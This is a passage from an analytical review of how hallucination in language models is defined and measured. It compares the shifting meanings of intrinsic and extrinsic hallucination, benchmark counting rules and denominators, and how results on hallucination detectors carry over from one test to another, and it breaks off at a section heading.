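One likely reason is that researchers take definitions from surveys instead of the papers that introduced them. This happens even in the audits themselves. Kim and colleagues credit the "foundational" division into intrinsic and extrinsic to the 2022 survey by Ji and colleagues, and do not include the paper by Maynez and colleagues in their 122 references. Schmidtová and colleagues also attribute the distinction to the survey when they review earlier definitions. Both describe the survey's wording accurately,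 but a reader who follows the citation will not learn that the terms once had different meanings.

*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) counted 12 surveys of hallucination in language processing from 2024 alone. It seems plausible that authors cite these surveys to save time, but this is conjecture. Nobody has measured how many papers take the two categories from a survey, and a list of references can't show which works an author read.

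Definitions also change when researchers carry them from one task to another. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found different attributes in work on chatbots, summaries and translation, which is good evidence that meanings differ between tasks. It is harder to show that moving between tasks caused the differences. Huang and colleagues, and later Bang and colleagues, said they changed the categories because of the move to general-purpose models, but Ji and colleagues gave no reason. Their survey gives a general definition first and discusses each task in a later section, so a translation researcher could adopt the definition without reading about summarization, where it came from, though it is unknown whether many did.

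The evidence on peer review is indirect. Several leading conferences require authors to complete a checklist, which includes a request for the full instructions given to human annotators. Schmidtová and colleagues looked at 47 papers subject to this requirement and found that 14 (30%) did not provide their guidelines. At ACL, one of the field's most prestigious conferences, 9 of 17 evaluations came with guidelines. At INLG, a smaller conference that does not require the checklist, 7 of 8 did. These numbers are small, but they show that reviewers accepted papers without the instructions that would reveal what annotators had counted as a hallucination.

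These audits and surveys don't show that reviewers overlook faulty definitions. Sixteen of the 17 ACL evaluations included a definition, and Schmidtová and colleagues did not check whether the definitions matched the works cited for them. A reviewer who has seen "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" many times may well see no reason to look up the original paper, but no study has tested this. The ICLR conference publishes its reviews, so researchers could at least find out how often reviewers ask authors what they mean by "hallucination".

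## What hallucination benchmarks count

The designers of a hallucination benchmark have to decide which outputs lose points. They choose what to check the outputs against and whether to score whole responses, spans of words or single claims. They also decide how to treat abstentions and true statements that aren't in the source, and what to divide by when calculating the hallucination rate. Teams that make different choices can report different hallucination rates, and even different winners, for the same outputs.

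### Benchmarks that check against a source

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collected 17,790 responses from six models on 2,965 tasks with source material. The models answered everyday questions using three passages for each, described restaurants and bars from structured data and customer reviews, or summarized news. Annotators marked every span that conflicted with the source material or was not supported by it, and found at least one such span in 43.1% of the responses.

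The annotators labelled each span as a conflict or as "baseless information", and as evident or subtle. In one evident conflict, a model wrote that a team "airlifted" 500 injured people to Kathmandu, although the article said most of them had gone by road. In one case of subtle baseless information, another model stated that a restaurant's happy hour ran from 4 to 7 pm, when the customer review had only called it amazing.

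Baseless information is extrinsic in the 2022 sense, because the source neither supports nor contradicts it. It is intrinsic in the 2025 sense, because Bang and colleagues include anything the input does not support. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, follow the 2025 definitions and classify every hallucination in RAGTruth as intrinsic. Since Niu and colleagues found baseless information to be much more common than conflicts, most of the hallucinations in the dataset change category between the 2022 and 2025 senses. The 2020 sense divides them differently again. "Airlifted" would probably be extrinsic in that sense, despite being a conflict, because aircraft do not appear in the passage.

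Niu and colleagues counted additions as hallucinations even when they were true, such as the correct name of a local police officer whom the article didn't name. They reasoned that models often get such details wrong, partly because their knowledge may be out of date. But they tagged the additions that might be true so that other researchers could leave them out. The tag covers 13.5% of all spans, and between 25% and 37% of those in question answering, depending on the model.

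A second tag covers claims based on blank fields in the restaurant data. An empty field for outdoor seating leaves it unknown whether the restaurant has any, but models often wrote that it had none. Niu and colleagues marked such claims as baseless information. These claims account for 209 of the 354 spans they marked in GPT-4's restaurant descriptions, but only 69 of the 384 in GPT-3.5's.

With these tags, anyone can recount the errors under other rules. The table shows these recounts for the two OpenAI models, which produced 2,965 responses each.

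| What counts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with at least one marked span | 401 | 406 |
| All marked spans | 533 | 485 |
| Spans, leaving out additions that may be true | 434 | 436 |
| Spans, leaving out misread blanks | 464 | 276 |

GPT-4 has 48 fewer hallucinated spans than GPT-3.5, but this lead disappears if true additions aren't counted and grows to 188 if misread blanks aren't counted. The share of responses containing a hallucination is nearly the same for the two models, at 13.5% and 13.7%. Niu and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 had the lowest hallucination frequency of the six models, which is correct for spans but not for responses. Spans carry more information, but pairs of annotators agreed on 78.8% of them, compared with 91.8% of responses.

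FaithBench, a collection of annotated summaries, labels true additions separately from other hallucinations. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), annotators called a hallucination "benign" if the article lacked the information but world knowledge supported it, "unwanted" if it was contradictory or unsupported, and "questionable" if they could not decide. A summary that correctly placed the Tarrow Bridge over the River Wen would contain a benign hallucination if the article did not name the river. The collection covers 75 articles, each summarized by ten models. Its designers chose articles on which automatic detectors had often disagreed, so the share of hallucinated summaries in FaithBench reflects difficult cases and is a poor guide to how often models hallucinate in ordinary use.

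Those articles came from the software company Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, which ranks models by how often a trained classifier judges their summaries to be inconsistent with a news article. Abstention affects even these results, because some models refuse to summarize some documents. An early version left out documents that some models had refused, and GPT-4 Turbo looked comparable to GPT-4. On the full set, which both models had summarized, GPT-4 Turbo was about 0.3% worse.

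### Benchmarks that ask questions without a document

SimpleQA sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. It reports the share of correct answers among all questions and among attempted questions. Bang and colleagues suggest using the share of attempted answers that are incorrect as a hallucination rate, whereas OpenAI's 2025 post on hallucinations used the share of all questions answered incorrectly.

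*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, uses a third formula. It divides the number of incorrect answers by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and refusals. The resulting hallucination rate measures how often a model that fails to give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of a partial answer or a refusal.

HalluLens is meant to measure answers against the training data, with Wikipedia as a proxy. For the short-answer test, a language model writes 5,000 questions from Wikipedia pages, and another model, Llama-3.1-70B, judges the answers. Answers judged incorrect or unverifiable count as hallucinations. In the long-answer test, a model splits each response into separate claims and checks them against Wikipedia passages. A true claim that appears only in other sources therefore counts as unsupported, even if the tested model learned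 it in training.

| Benchmark | Checked against | Unit | True additions | Abstention | Rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Supplied material | Response or span | Count, with a tag | Leaves nothing to mark | All responses |
| FaithBench | Article | Marked passage | "Benign" | No separate label | Summaries |
| Vectara, early version | Article | Summary | Count in principle | Document removed | Remaining summaries |
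| SimpleQA | World | Answer | Do not arise | Separate category | All questions, or attempted ones |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | World | Chosen answer | Do not arise | Correct for some questions | All questions |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | World | Answer | Do not arise | Lowers the rate | Responses that are not correct |
| HalluLens, short answers | Training data, through Wikipedia | Answer | Do not arise | Separate rate | Attempted answers |
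| HalluLens, long answers | Training data, through Wikipedia | Claim | Count if Wikipedia lacks them | Separate rate | Claims made |

Whether a benchmark checks answers against the world or against the training data matters less in practice than the definitions suggest. Bang and colleagues found that their short-answer test and SimpleQA ranked models similarly. About 80% of SimpleQA's questions come from Wikipedia, so both benchmarks mostly test whether a model remembers facts from Wikipedia.

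### The criticisms of TruthfulQA

The two standards differ more on TruthfulQA, a 2022 benchmark that tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Surveys often list it as a hallucination benchmark. Bang and colleagues object that models usually learn these misconceptions from their training data, so repeating one is not a hallucination in the 2025 sense.

Their other criticisms apply under any definition of hallucination. They report that TruthfulQA is saturated because its questions have entered models' training data, and that some of its official answers are wrong or out of date. According to one answer, recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country, but Thailand decriminalized the drug for a time after the benchmark appeared. The question also asks only where "weed" is legal, which could include medical use. For some questions, the official correct answers include "I have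 no comment".

The usual scoring method is another problem. Evaluators calculate how probable the model finds the wording of each option and count the most probable one as its choice, without having it write an answer. A model may therefore "choose" a false answer because the wording is closer to its own style. When Bang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-405B write full answers, they found more than 200 questions, about a quarter of the test, that were scored "incorrect" although the model could have been right. For example, the official answer to who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar" is that nobody knows. Llama replied that people often attribute the line to Sigmund Freud, but that there is no solid evidence he said it.

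This analysis covers only one model, Meta's Llama, and several of the researchers worked at Meta. Some of the disputed answers are matters of judgment. The correct answer in TruthfulQA's key is that nothing in particular happens if you wake a sleepwalker, while Llama gave reasons to avoid doing so, and either answer is defensible. Even so, a scoring method whose results differ this often from a model's written answers is a poor guide to what its users will read.

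### One set of answers, several rates

HalluLens's short-answer results show how much depends on the denominator. The models are now of historical interest only, but the arithmetic applies to any test that allows abstention. If C, W and D are the numbers of correct, wrong and declined responses, the three rates in use are:

share of all prompts = W / (C + W + D)

share of attempted answers = W / (C + W)

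share of responses that are not correct = W / (W + D)

Bang and colleagues reported refusals, correct answers and errors among attempted answers. The other rows of the table follow from those figures. All numbers are percentages, except those in the last row, which are percentage points.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-405B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 83.09 | 56.77 | 4.13 |
| Correct | 8.73 | 31.62 | 52.59 |
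| Wrong, of attempted answers | 48.37 | 26.84 | 45.15 |
| Wrong, of all prompts | 8.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong, of responses that are not correct | 9.0 | 17.0 | 91.3 |
| Correct minus wrong | 0.6 | 20.0 | 9.3 |

When the models attempt an answer, the large Llama model makes errors far less often than the small one. But the large model gives more wrong answers over all prompts, because the small one declines five out of six questions. GPT-4o gives the most correct answers of the three models and by far the most wrong ones.

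The judge's mistakes make the reversal between the two Llama models less certain. When the researchers checked the judge, it was wrong in 3.3% of cases about whether a model had declined, and the two Llama models are only 3.4 points apart over all prompts. If most of those mistakes went in one direction, they could account for that gap, but not for the gap of more than 30 points between either model and GPT-4o.

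Each denominator suits a different purpose. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs the share of attempted answers that are wrong. A company estimating how many wrong answers its customers will see needs the share of all prompts that get a wrong answer. Wrong answers as a share of all responses that are not correct, including those where the model declines to answer, measure only whether a model admits ignorance, not how much it knows.

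The same arithmetic affects the strongest current models. In the AA-Omniscience results, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. This is about 13% of its attempted answers, if partial answers are ignored, but roughly 57% of its responses that were not correct. (Both published figures are rounded, so the last number could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

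Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on that board, at 4%. It gave fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.2 by any of the three formulas, but it also gave fewer correct ones. The third-highest net score on the board is 64, and Gemini 4 Carbon's can't be higher than that, so it can't have answered more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. On an earlier version of the board, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%, and a program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

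### Do source-based and world-based rankings agree?

Answering this question requires scores for the same models on both kinds of test. *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a Google project, provided them in December 2025. Its Grounding test measures whether responses stick to a supplied document, and its Parametric test measures whether a model can answer factual questions from memory. The table shows the accuracy of the eight models with the best overall scores. Newer models have since replaced these eight.

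| Model | Grounding, % (rank) | Parametric, % (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 (4) | 76.4 (1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 (1) | 63.2 (2) |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 (3) | 55.8 (5) |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 (6) | 58.6 (3) |
| o3 | 36.2 (8) | 57.1 (4) |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 (5) | 30.6 (8) |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 (7) | 51.5 (6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 (2) | 30.7 (7) |

The two rankings barely agree. Eight models make 28 pairs, and the tests put 15 pairs in the same order and 13 in opposite orders, about what chance would produce. Some of these differences are too small to matter, but among the 21 pairs that the 95% confidence intervals separate on both tests, 13 are in the same order and 8 are in opposite orders.

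The choice of models exaggerates the disagreement. The table shows the eight models with the highest average score over four tests, and a model that did badly on one test could only make the top eight by doing well on others. A wider selection, including weak models that do badly on every test, would probably show more agreement. But people choosing among the best models face roughly the comparison in the table, where a good rank on one test did little to predict a good rank on the other.

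Newer models can show the same split. Claude Mythos 5.1 improved at reporting its inputs but gave more wrong answers from memory. But that comparison covers only one company's models and cannot replace a ranking.

Extensive knowledge from training can even make a model less faithful to a document. In FaithEval, another benchmark that Bang and colleagues recommend, some of the supplied passages contradict common knowledge, and the correct answer is whatever the passage states. Models often gave the answer that matched their training instead, which a test based on real-world facts would mark correct.

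Abstention also contributes to the split in the FACTS results. Accuracy counts only correct answers, so declining a question lowers a model's score as much as answering it wrongly. Claude 4.5 Opus came last of the eight models on the Parametric test. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis (2025) had attributed Anthropic's lead on AA-Omniscience to a low hallucination rate, and OpenAI's and xAI's positions mainly to higher accuracy. Claude's poor Parametric score may reflect caution as well as gaps in knowledge, although the two results may be for different versions of Claude.

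### Difficulty, judges and contamination

Benchmarks can also disagree for reasons unrelated to definitions, the simplest being that some questions are harder than others. When Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. Vectara similarly replaced its dataset because so many models had clustered near the top of the old leaderboard.

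Harder questions can change how models rank as well as their scores. In HalluLens, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet hallucinated more on questions about obscure subjects, while the rate for Llama-3.1-405B stayed fairly steady. A test with more obscure questions would therefore favor Llama, even with the same definition of hallucination and denominator.

Changing the judge and test material can make an even larger difference. In December 2024, according to Bang and colleagues, Vectara's leaderboard gave GPT-4o a hallucination rate of 1.5% and Llama-3.3-70B a rate of 4.0%. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports rates of 15.85% and 16.44% under FaithJudge, a method in which a language model judges outputs using human-annotated examples. Both leaderboards check outputs against a source, so the tenfold increase for GPT-4o did not come from a new reference standard. But FaithJudge changed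 both the judge and the mix of tasks, and the version of GPT-4o may have differed too, so these figures can't show how much each change contributed.

Contamination, when test questions end up in a model's training data, is a serious problem for old public benchmarks such as TruthfulQA. Artificial Analysis looked for it in AA-Omniscience by comparing 86 models' scores on published and private questions. A model that had memorized the published questions should do better on them, but on average the models scored 0.2 points lower on the published questions, and the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated. Bang and colleagues try to avoid contamination by generating new questions for each evaluation.

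The recounts of RAGTruth and HalluLens are the best evidence that counting rules matter by themselves, because only the rule changes while the outputs and judgments stay the same. The FACTS comparison is weaker evidence because its two tests differ in task and difficulty as well as reference standard. We therefore can't attribute the difference in their results entirely to the definition of hallucination.

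### Different abilities under one name

A defender of these benchmarks could reply that they were never meant to agree, because reporting a document accurately, remembering facts and admitting ignorance are different abilities, and a test may properly measure just one of them. HalluLens supports this reply, since models rank differently across its tests even though the tests share one definition of hallucination. GPT-4o had the largest share of supported claims in the long-answer test (71%). But when asked about invented animals, medicines, businesses and other things, it treated them as real 42% of the time and came tenth of 13 models. Llama-3.1-8B came tenth for supported claims but second in the test of invented things. Neither test is wrong, and averaging their scores would hide these differences.

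The reply justifies having several benchmarks, but people still make mistakes when they treat a result from one as if it came from another. In December 2025, an archive choosing a model to summarize its records would have preferred o3 (57.1%) to Gemini 2.5 Flash (30.7%) if it had looked only at the FACTS memory test. On the test that resembled its task, Flash scored 69.9% and o3 scored 36.2%.

Comparing the rates is even riskier. Fable 5.2's rate of roughly 57% on AA-Omniscience and GPT-4o's 1.5% on Vectara's old board are both called "hallucination rates", and lower is better for both. But the first is a share of only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, on a test from which the easy questions had been removed, while the second is a share of all summaries of news articles. It would be a serious mistake to conclude from these rates that GPT-4o, the older model, is more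 reliable.

Liu and colleagues argue that benchmark designers should state which "world" they check outputs against. Readers would then know whether that world is a document or the facts, but they still wouldn't know the rate's denominator. Artificial Analysis prints its formula beside the results, so a careful reader can see what the rate means, but a headline or sales presentation that repeats only the percentage leaves the formula out.

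The company judges hallucination by a different standard in its version of a benchmark for legal work. Graders check each piece of work against the task's source documents, and work with a serious hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. A law firm that cares about this result can't infer it from a model's AA-Omniscience rate, which concerns questions answered from memory.

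## Experiments on detecting and reducing hallucination

Some methods detect hallucinations by scoring a model's outputs, and others try to prevent or correct them. Researchers develop these methods on particular benchmarks, so a method that works for one meaning of "hallucination" may fail for another. In experiments since 2025, results on one test often did not carry over to another. The evidence that the change of meaning caused this is much weaker, because the tests also differ in task, length and difficulty.

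### Forty-six estimators on four tests

Many detectors estimate the model's uncertainty. The simplest use the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Others have the model answer the same question ten times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. Some use attention, the internal weights that set how strongly each earlier word affects the next one. Others ask the model whether its own answer is true.

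Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 of these estimators on four datasets. One was RAGTruth, whose hallucinations are all intrinsic in the 2025 sense. The other three were HalluLens tests of extrinsic hallucination, which cover short answers, long answers, and questions about things that don't exist. RAGTruth's human labels cover a fixed set of old responses by six models, so the researchers used the three small open models among the six (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, all now obsolete) and ran the old responses back through them to recover each word's probability.

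Their main measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that an estimator gives a randomly chosen hallucinated response a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. A value below 0.5 means that the estimator tends to give hallucinated responses lower uncertainty scores than sound ones. The table shows averages over the three models for three of the estimators and for response length.

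| Score based on | RAGTruth | Short answers | Long answers | Nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole response | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Agreement in meaning with sampled answers | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Attention | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Length of the response | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Agreement with sampled answers worked as well as any other estimator on short answers but was worse than guessing on RAGTruth. The contrast was sharper for single models. With Mistral, another estimator based on sampled answers scored 0.81 on short answers and 0.29 on RAGTruth. Using it to discard doubtful RAGTruth responses would have removed mostly the wrong ones.

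To compare whole rankings of estimators, the researchers used Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of estimators and checks whether two tests put the pair in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Tau measures how closely two rankings of detectors agree. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When Agnimo and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the dataset, the average tau was only 0.09 to 0.13, depending on the model. The rankings from two datasets therefore agreed on the order of roughly 55 of every 100 pairs of detectors, compared with 50 by chance. When they kept the dataset fixed and changed the model, tau was 0.71 for long answers, 0.66 for short answers, 0.34 for RAGTruth and 0.30 for nonexistent things. A developer choosing a detector can't safely rely on a ranking from a different test.

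These figures don't show that intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations need different detectors. The four datasets make six pairs, and three of those pairs compare one extrinsic test with another. In the table, attention does well on RAGTruth, which is intrinsic under the 2025 distinction, and on nonexistent things, which are extrinsic. It does badly on long answers, which are also extrinsic. Knowing whether a test was intrinsic or extrinsic would not have helped predict which of these estimators worked on it.

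The tests also differ in what they count as an error. In RAGTruth, a response is an error if it contains at least one unsupported span. In the test on nonexistent things, it is an error if it fails to reject the false premise. In the test on long answers, it is an error if it scores below 0.5 on a measure that combines the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports with the number of supported claims, capped at 32. A response with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.476, so it counts as an error even though it contains no hallucination.

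In RAGTruth, 27% of the shortest fifth of the larger Llama model's responses contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. A longer response has more places for an unsupported span, so a program that only counts tokens can look like a good detector. Among responses of similar length, token count predicted hallucination barely better than guessing.

Some of the disagreement is probably also noise. The smaller Llama model accepted the false premise in 1,928 of 2,000 questions about nonexistent things, so its AUROC figures on that test depend on only 72 correct refusals.

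### Changing only the definition

RAGTruth allows a cleaner comparison because its two labels, conflict and baseless information, match intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination in the 2022 sense. Agnimo and colleagues ranked the estimators by how well they detected responses with conflicts, then by how well they detected responses with baseless information. The articles, responses and annotators were the same for both rankings.

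The two rankings were similar. Their Spearman correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.61 for the smaller Llama model, 0.85 for the larger one and 0.93 for Mistral. Spearman correlations are usually higher than Kendall's tau for the same data, so these numbers are not comparable with the earlier ones. The similarity suggests that the task affected the rankings more than the definition did.

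However, the two rankings agree partly because a response with both kinds of error counted in both. For the larger Llama model, 364 of the 616 responses with a conflict also contained baseless information. A comparison limited to responses with only one kind of error would be more informative.

The result also depended on how the researchers measured hallucination. In a further test, they replaced the yes-or-no label with the share of each response that annotators had marked, then measured how much the remaining responses improved as they discarded the most uncertain ones. By this measure, the two rankings were negatively correlated (−0.12 to −0.56), so estimators that worked better for conflicts tended to work worse for baseless information. But when the researchers correlated the uncertainty scores directly with the same shares, the two rankings were positively correlated again (0.18 to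 0.72). The reversal may therefore be due more to the discarding measure than to the two kinds of error.

Replacing the language model that judged the HalluLens answers barely changed the rankings of estimators, even though the two models' judgments of whether an answer was an error differed for 28% of Mistral's long answers. The old and new rankings had correlations of at least 0.91.

Conflicts were somewhat easier to detect than baseless information for all three models. The best AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.75 for conflicts and between 0.58 and 0.68 for baseless information. *HalluGen* (2025) reports a larger gap in image restoration. There, an intrinsic hallucination is a detail that conflicts with the original measurement, and an extrinsic one is a false detail that the measurement doesn't rule out. A single detector, given both the restored image and the measurement, had an AUROC of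 0.91 for intrinsic errors and 0.77 for extrinsic ones.

The hallucinations in that test were artificial, and results for images may not apply to text. But the explanation is plausible for both, since the input contains evidence against a claim that conflicts with it, but not against one that only adds to it. A detector will therefore tend to look better if its designers test it mainly on conflicts. Comparing a score for "intrinsic hallucination" in the 2022 sense with one in the 2025 sense is risky for this reason, because the 2025 sense also covers unsupported additions.

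### Sampled answers and attention

In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) argue that intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination need different detectors. They tested several detection methods on six open models. For extrinsic hallucination, they used HalluLens questions, some with short factual answers and some about nonexistent things. For intrinsic hallucination, they used questions that the supplied passage cannot answer, passages that contradict common knowledge, and passages that contradict themselves.

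Semantic entropy did best on the extrinsic tests. This method sorts ten sampled answers into groups by meaning, then measures how widely they are spread across the groups. It did poorly on the intrinsic tests, where methods based on attention to the input did better. For example, on self-contradictory passages with Qwen 2.5 7B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.47, while a method that averages attention over all the input words had 0.72. Hajji and colleagues suggest that a model gives a different answer each time when it lacks a fact, but similar answers when the passage contradicts itself.

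That explanation makes sense, but the experiment gives less support to the idea that attention to the input is what matters. The original attention method, which considers only the weight on the previous word, had already scored 0.71 on the same passages. Hajji and colleagues also tuned a setting of the attention methods on the benchmarks they used for the comparison, but describe no similar tuning for semantic entropy.

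The original attention method did much worse in the experiments by Agnimo and colleagues, where its average AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.44, which is worse than guessing. Both groups call their test intrinsic, but the method looked useful only in the other group's test. The models and settings differed, and RAGTruth responses are much longer than answers to single questions, so it is impossible to tell from these results which difference was responsible.

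Changing definitions could directly harm these experiments. Hajji and colleagues cite the 2022 survey by Ji and colleagues when they say extrinsic hallucinations lack support in the training data, but that survey defined them by comparing the output with the source. Hajji and colleagues also classify an invented answer to an unanswerable question as intrinsic, although it would often be extrinsic under the 2022 definition.

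A developer who knows only the 2022 definition could choose the wrong method for catching unsupported additions in summaries. Under that definition, such additions are extrinsic hallucinations, so the developer might install semantic entropy after reading that it is best for extrinsic hallucinations. But Hajji and colleagues tested material that was not in the source passage under the heading "intrinsic", where semantic entropy did poorly.

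### Errors that rephrasing can correct

A method for reducing hallucinations has to suit their cause. *Unmasking Hallucinations* (2026) defines the two types by cause, with intrinsic hallucinations coming from a mismatch between the facts and what the model has learned, and extrinsic ones from a lack of access to outside knowledge the model needs. This gives the two words yet another meaning. Kim and colleagues ran experiments on a similar distinction but sensibly used different names for it.

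Kim and colleagues asked models factual questions without supplying a document, then asked again with different wordings, instructions and settings for random choice. They gave each question that a model had first failed one of three labels:

- A semantic illusion is an error that at least one of the other versions corrects. The name comes from psychology. People who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", even though they know that the ark was Noah's.
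- A confabulation is an error that no version corrects, with the model sounding sure of itself every time.
- Expressed uncertainty covers questions that the model never answers correctly but for which it admits at least once that it is unsure. Kim and colleagues do not count this as hallucination.

For instance, a model might answer from memory that the Tarrow Bridge dates from 1921, although the correct year is 1912. The error is a semantic illusion if the model gives the correct year when someone rephrases the question, and a confabulation if it confidently gives a wrong year every time.

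These labels do not match intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. The questions came without documents, so none of the errors could misreport a source. Under the 2025 definitions, they are all extrinsic, except any that repeat mistakes in the training data, which don't count as hallucinations. In a summary, an error that contradicts the article and one that adds to it could each disappear or persist when someone rewords the request. "Confabulation" is also narrower here than in NIST's guidance, where it covers hallucination in general.

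Kim and colleagues evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucination on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The seven uncertainty-based methods corrected an average of 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 3.9% of the confabulations. They failed to detect about a third of each type, so they corrected an even smaller share of all errors. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, a modest result given that missing knowledge is supposedly what causes these errors. Kim and colleagues suggest that methods should check whether the added information is what the model lacked.

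Part of the gap between 29.5% and 3.9% follows from how the labels are defined. For a typical semantic illusion, Llama answered correctly on 13% of the rewordings and Gemma on 17%. Rewording the question would therefore correct some semantic illusions but no confabulations, because an error is labeled a confabulation only if the model fails on every version of the question. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods saw only the original question and that the gap also appears for methods that never rephrase. This is good evidence that the labels predict which errors are easy to fix. The researchers would have to compare the methods with a plain second attempt to show that the methods themselves help.

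The labels also depend on how many rewordings the researchers try. As they added more, they had to reclassify roughly a fifth of confabulations as semantic illusions, so they treat the number of confabulations as an upper limit on the errors that rephrasing cannot fix.

Under three instructions that asked only for an answer, 36% of the models' errors were confabulations. Kim and colleagues then added a fourth instruction, which told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, and this changed the results considerably.

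| Share of errors | Answer-only instructions | With "I don't know" added |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

The experiment mostly relabelled errors without correcting them, though a company could describe the result as an 89% reduction in confabulation. Each label was based on a model's answers under all the instructions together, so a single "I don't know" in reply to the new instruction was enough to move a question out of the confabulation category, even though the confident wrong answers to the other three instructions remained. The experiment does usefully show that the models could identify many of these questions as doubtful when invited to.

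Whether a test counts "I don't know" as a hallucination also affects how good a detector looks. Without the added instruction, the uncertainty-based detectors gave their highest average hallucination scores to expressed uncertainty (0.61), ahead of confabulations (0.54) and semantic illusions (0.43). If a test counts expressed uncertainty as hallucination, these detectors get credit for flagging what the answer already makes clear. With the added instruction, they missed on average half of the remaining confabulations, but miss rates varied enormously between the seven methods, so the average is only a rough guide to any one of them.

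### Turning extrinsic errors into intrinsic ones

A 2021 experiment shows that reducing one category of hallucination can create errors in the other. Chen and colleagues built a program that corrected news summaries by swapping in names and numbers from the article, then had people judge 95 of the summaries it had changed.

| Share of changed summaries | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 23.8% | 59.5% |
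| Extrinsic hallucination | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 1.7% | 29.1% |

Counting only extrinsic hallucinations would give a reduction of 87%, but the share of unfaithful summaries fell by 47%. The program changed just 13.3% of all summaries, so the gain over the whole set was probably about five percentage points.

Some of the new errors were unavoidable because the article did not always contain the right name or number. In other cases, the program made a correct summary wrong. For example, one summary said that police had arrested three fugitives. A reader could infer this from the article, although it never used the word "three". The program changed the number to two.

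The program could insert only material from the article, so every wrong insertion was intrinsic under the 2020 definition. Under the 2022 definition, a wrong insertion is intrinsic only if it contradicts the article. "Two fugitives" contradicts it, but a wrong name or number that the article neither confirms nor rules out would still be extrinsic. Recounting the same summaries under the 2022 definition might therefore show a smaller fall in extrinsic errors and a smaller rise in intrinsic ones.

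### What a 40% reduction can mean

The same drop in a model's wrong answers can have very different causes, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. Its developer could add retrieval, which corrects 16 of the wrong answers. The model could instead learn to recognize 16 of its wrong answers as doubtful and decline those questions. Or it could decline 40 questions at random, which would typically remove 16 wrong answers and 24 right ones.

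| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of all prompts | Wrong, of attempted answers | Wrong, of responses that are not correct | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 40% | 100% | 20 |
| Retrieval | 76 | 24 | 0 | 24% | 24% | 100% | 52 |
| Selective abstention | 60 | 24 | 16 | 24% | 28.6% | 60% | 36 |
| Indiscriminate abstention | 36 | 24 | 40 | 24% | 40% | 37.5% | 12 |

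In all three cases the number of wrong answers falls from 40 to 24, so the developer can truthfully announce 40% fewer hallucinations. The cases differ in the share of attempted answers that are wrong, which falls to 24% with retrieval and 28.6% with selective abstention. With indiscriminate abstention it stays at 40%, because the model is no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

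Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, ranks the three systems in the opposite order. Retrieval appears to achieve nothing, since the model still never declines to answer, and declining at random looks best. A reader who used this rate to judge usefulness would pick the worst of the three systems. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones would reveal the mistake, since that score drops from 20 to 12 when the model declines at random.

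A new definition alone can produce the same reduction. If 16 of the 40 wrong answers repeat outdated or mistaken statements from the training data, only the other 24 are hallucinations in the 2025 sense. A developer who used the everyday sense in one report and the 2025 sense in the next could claim 40% fewer hallucinations even though users received the same 40 wrong answers. Readers could notice this only if both reports stated their definitions.

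In long answers, a model can also make fewer false statements by saying less. In the long-answer test by Agnimo and colleagues, the smaller Llama model wrote about 35 claims per response, of which roughly 22 lacked support. The larger one wrote about 19, of which 11 lacked support. It made half as many unsupported claims, but its average share of supported claims was only slightly higher (42% against 37%). Nearly all of its responses reached a 256-token limit, which helped keep the count down for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

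### Two company comparisons

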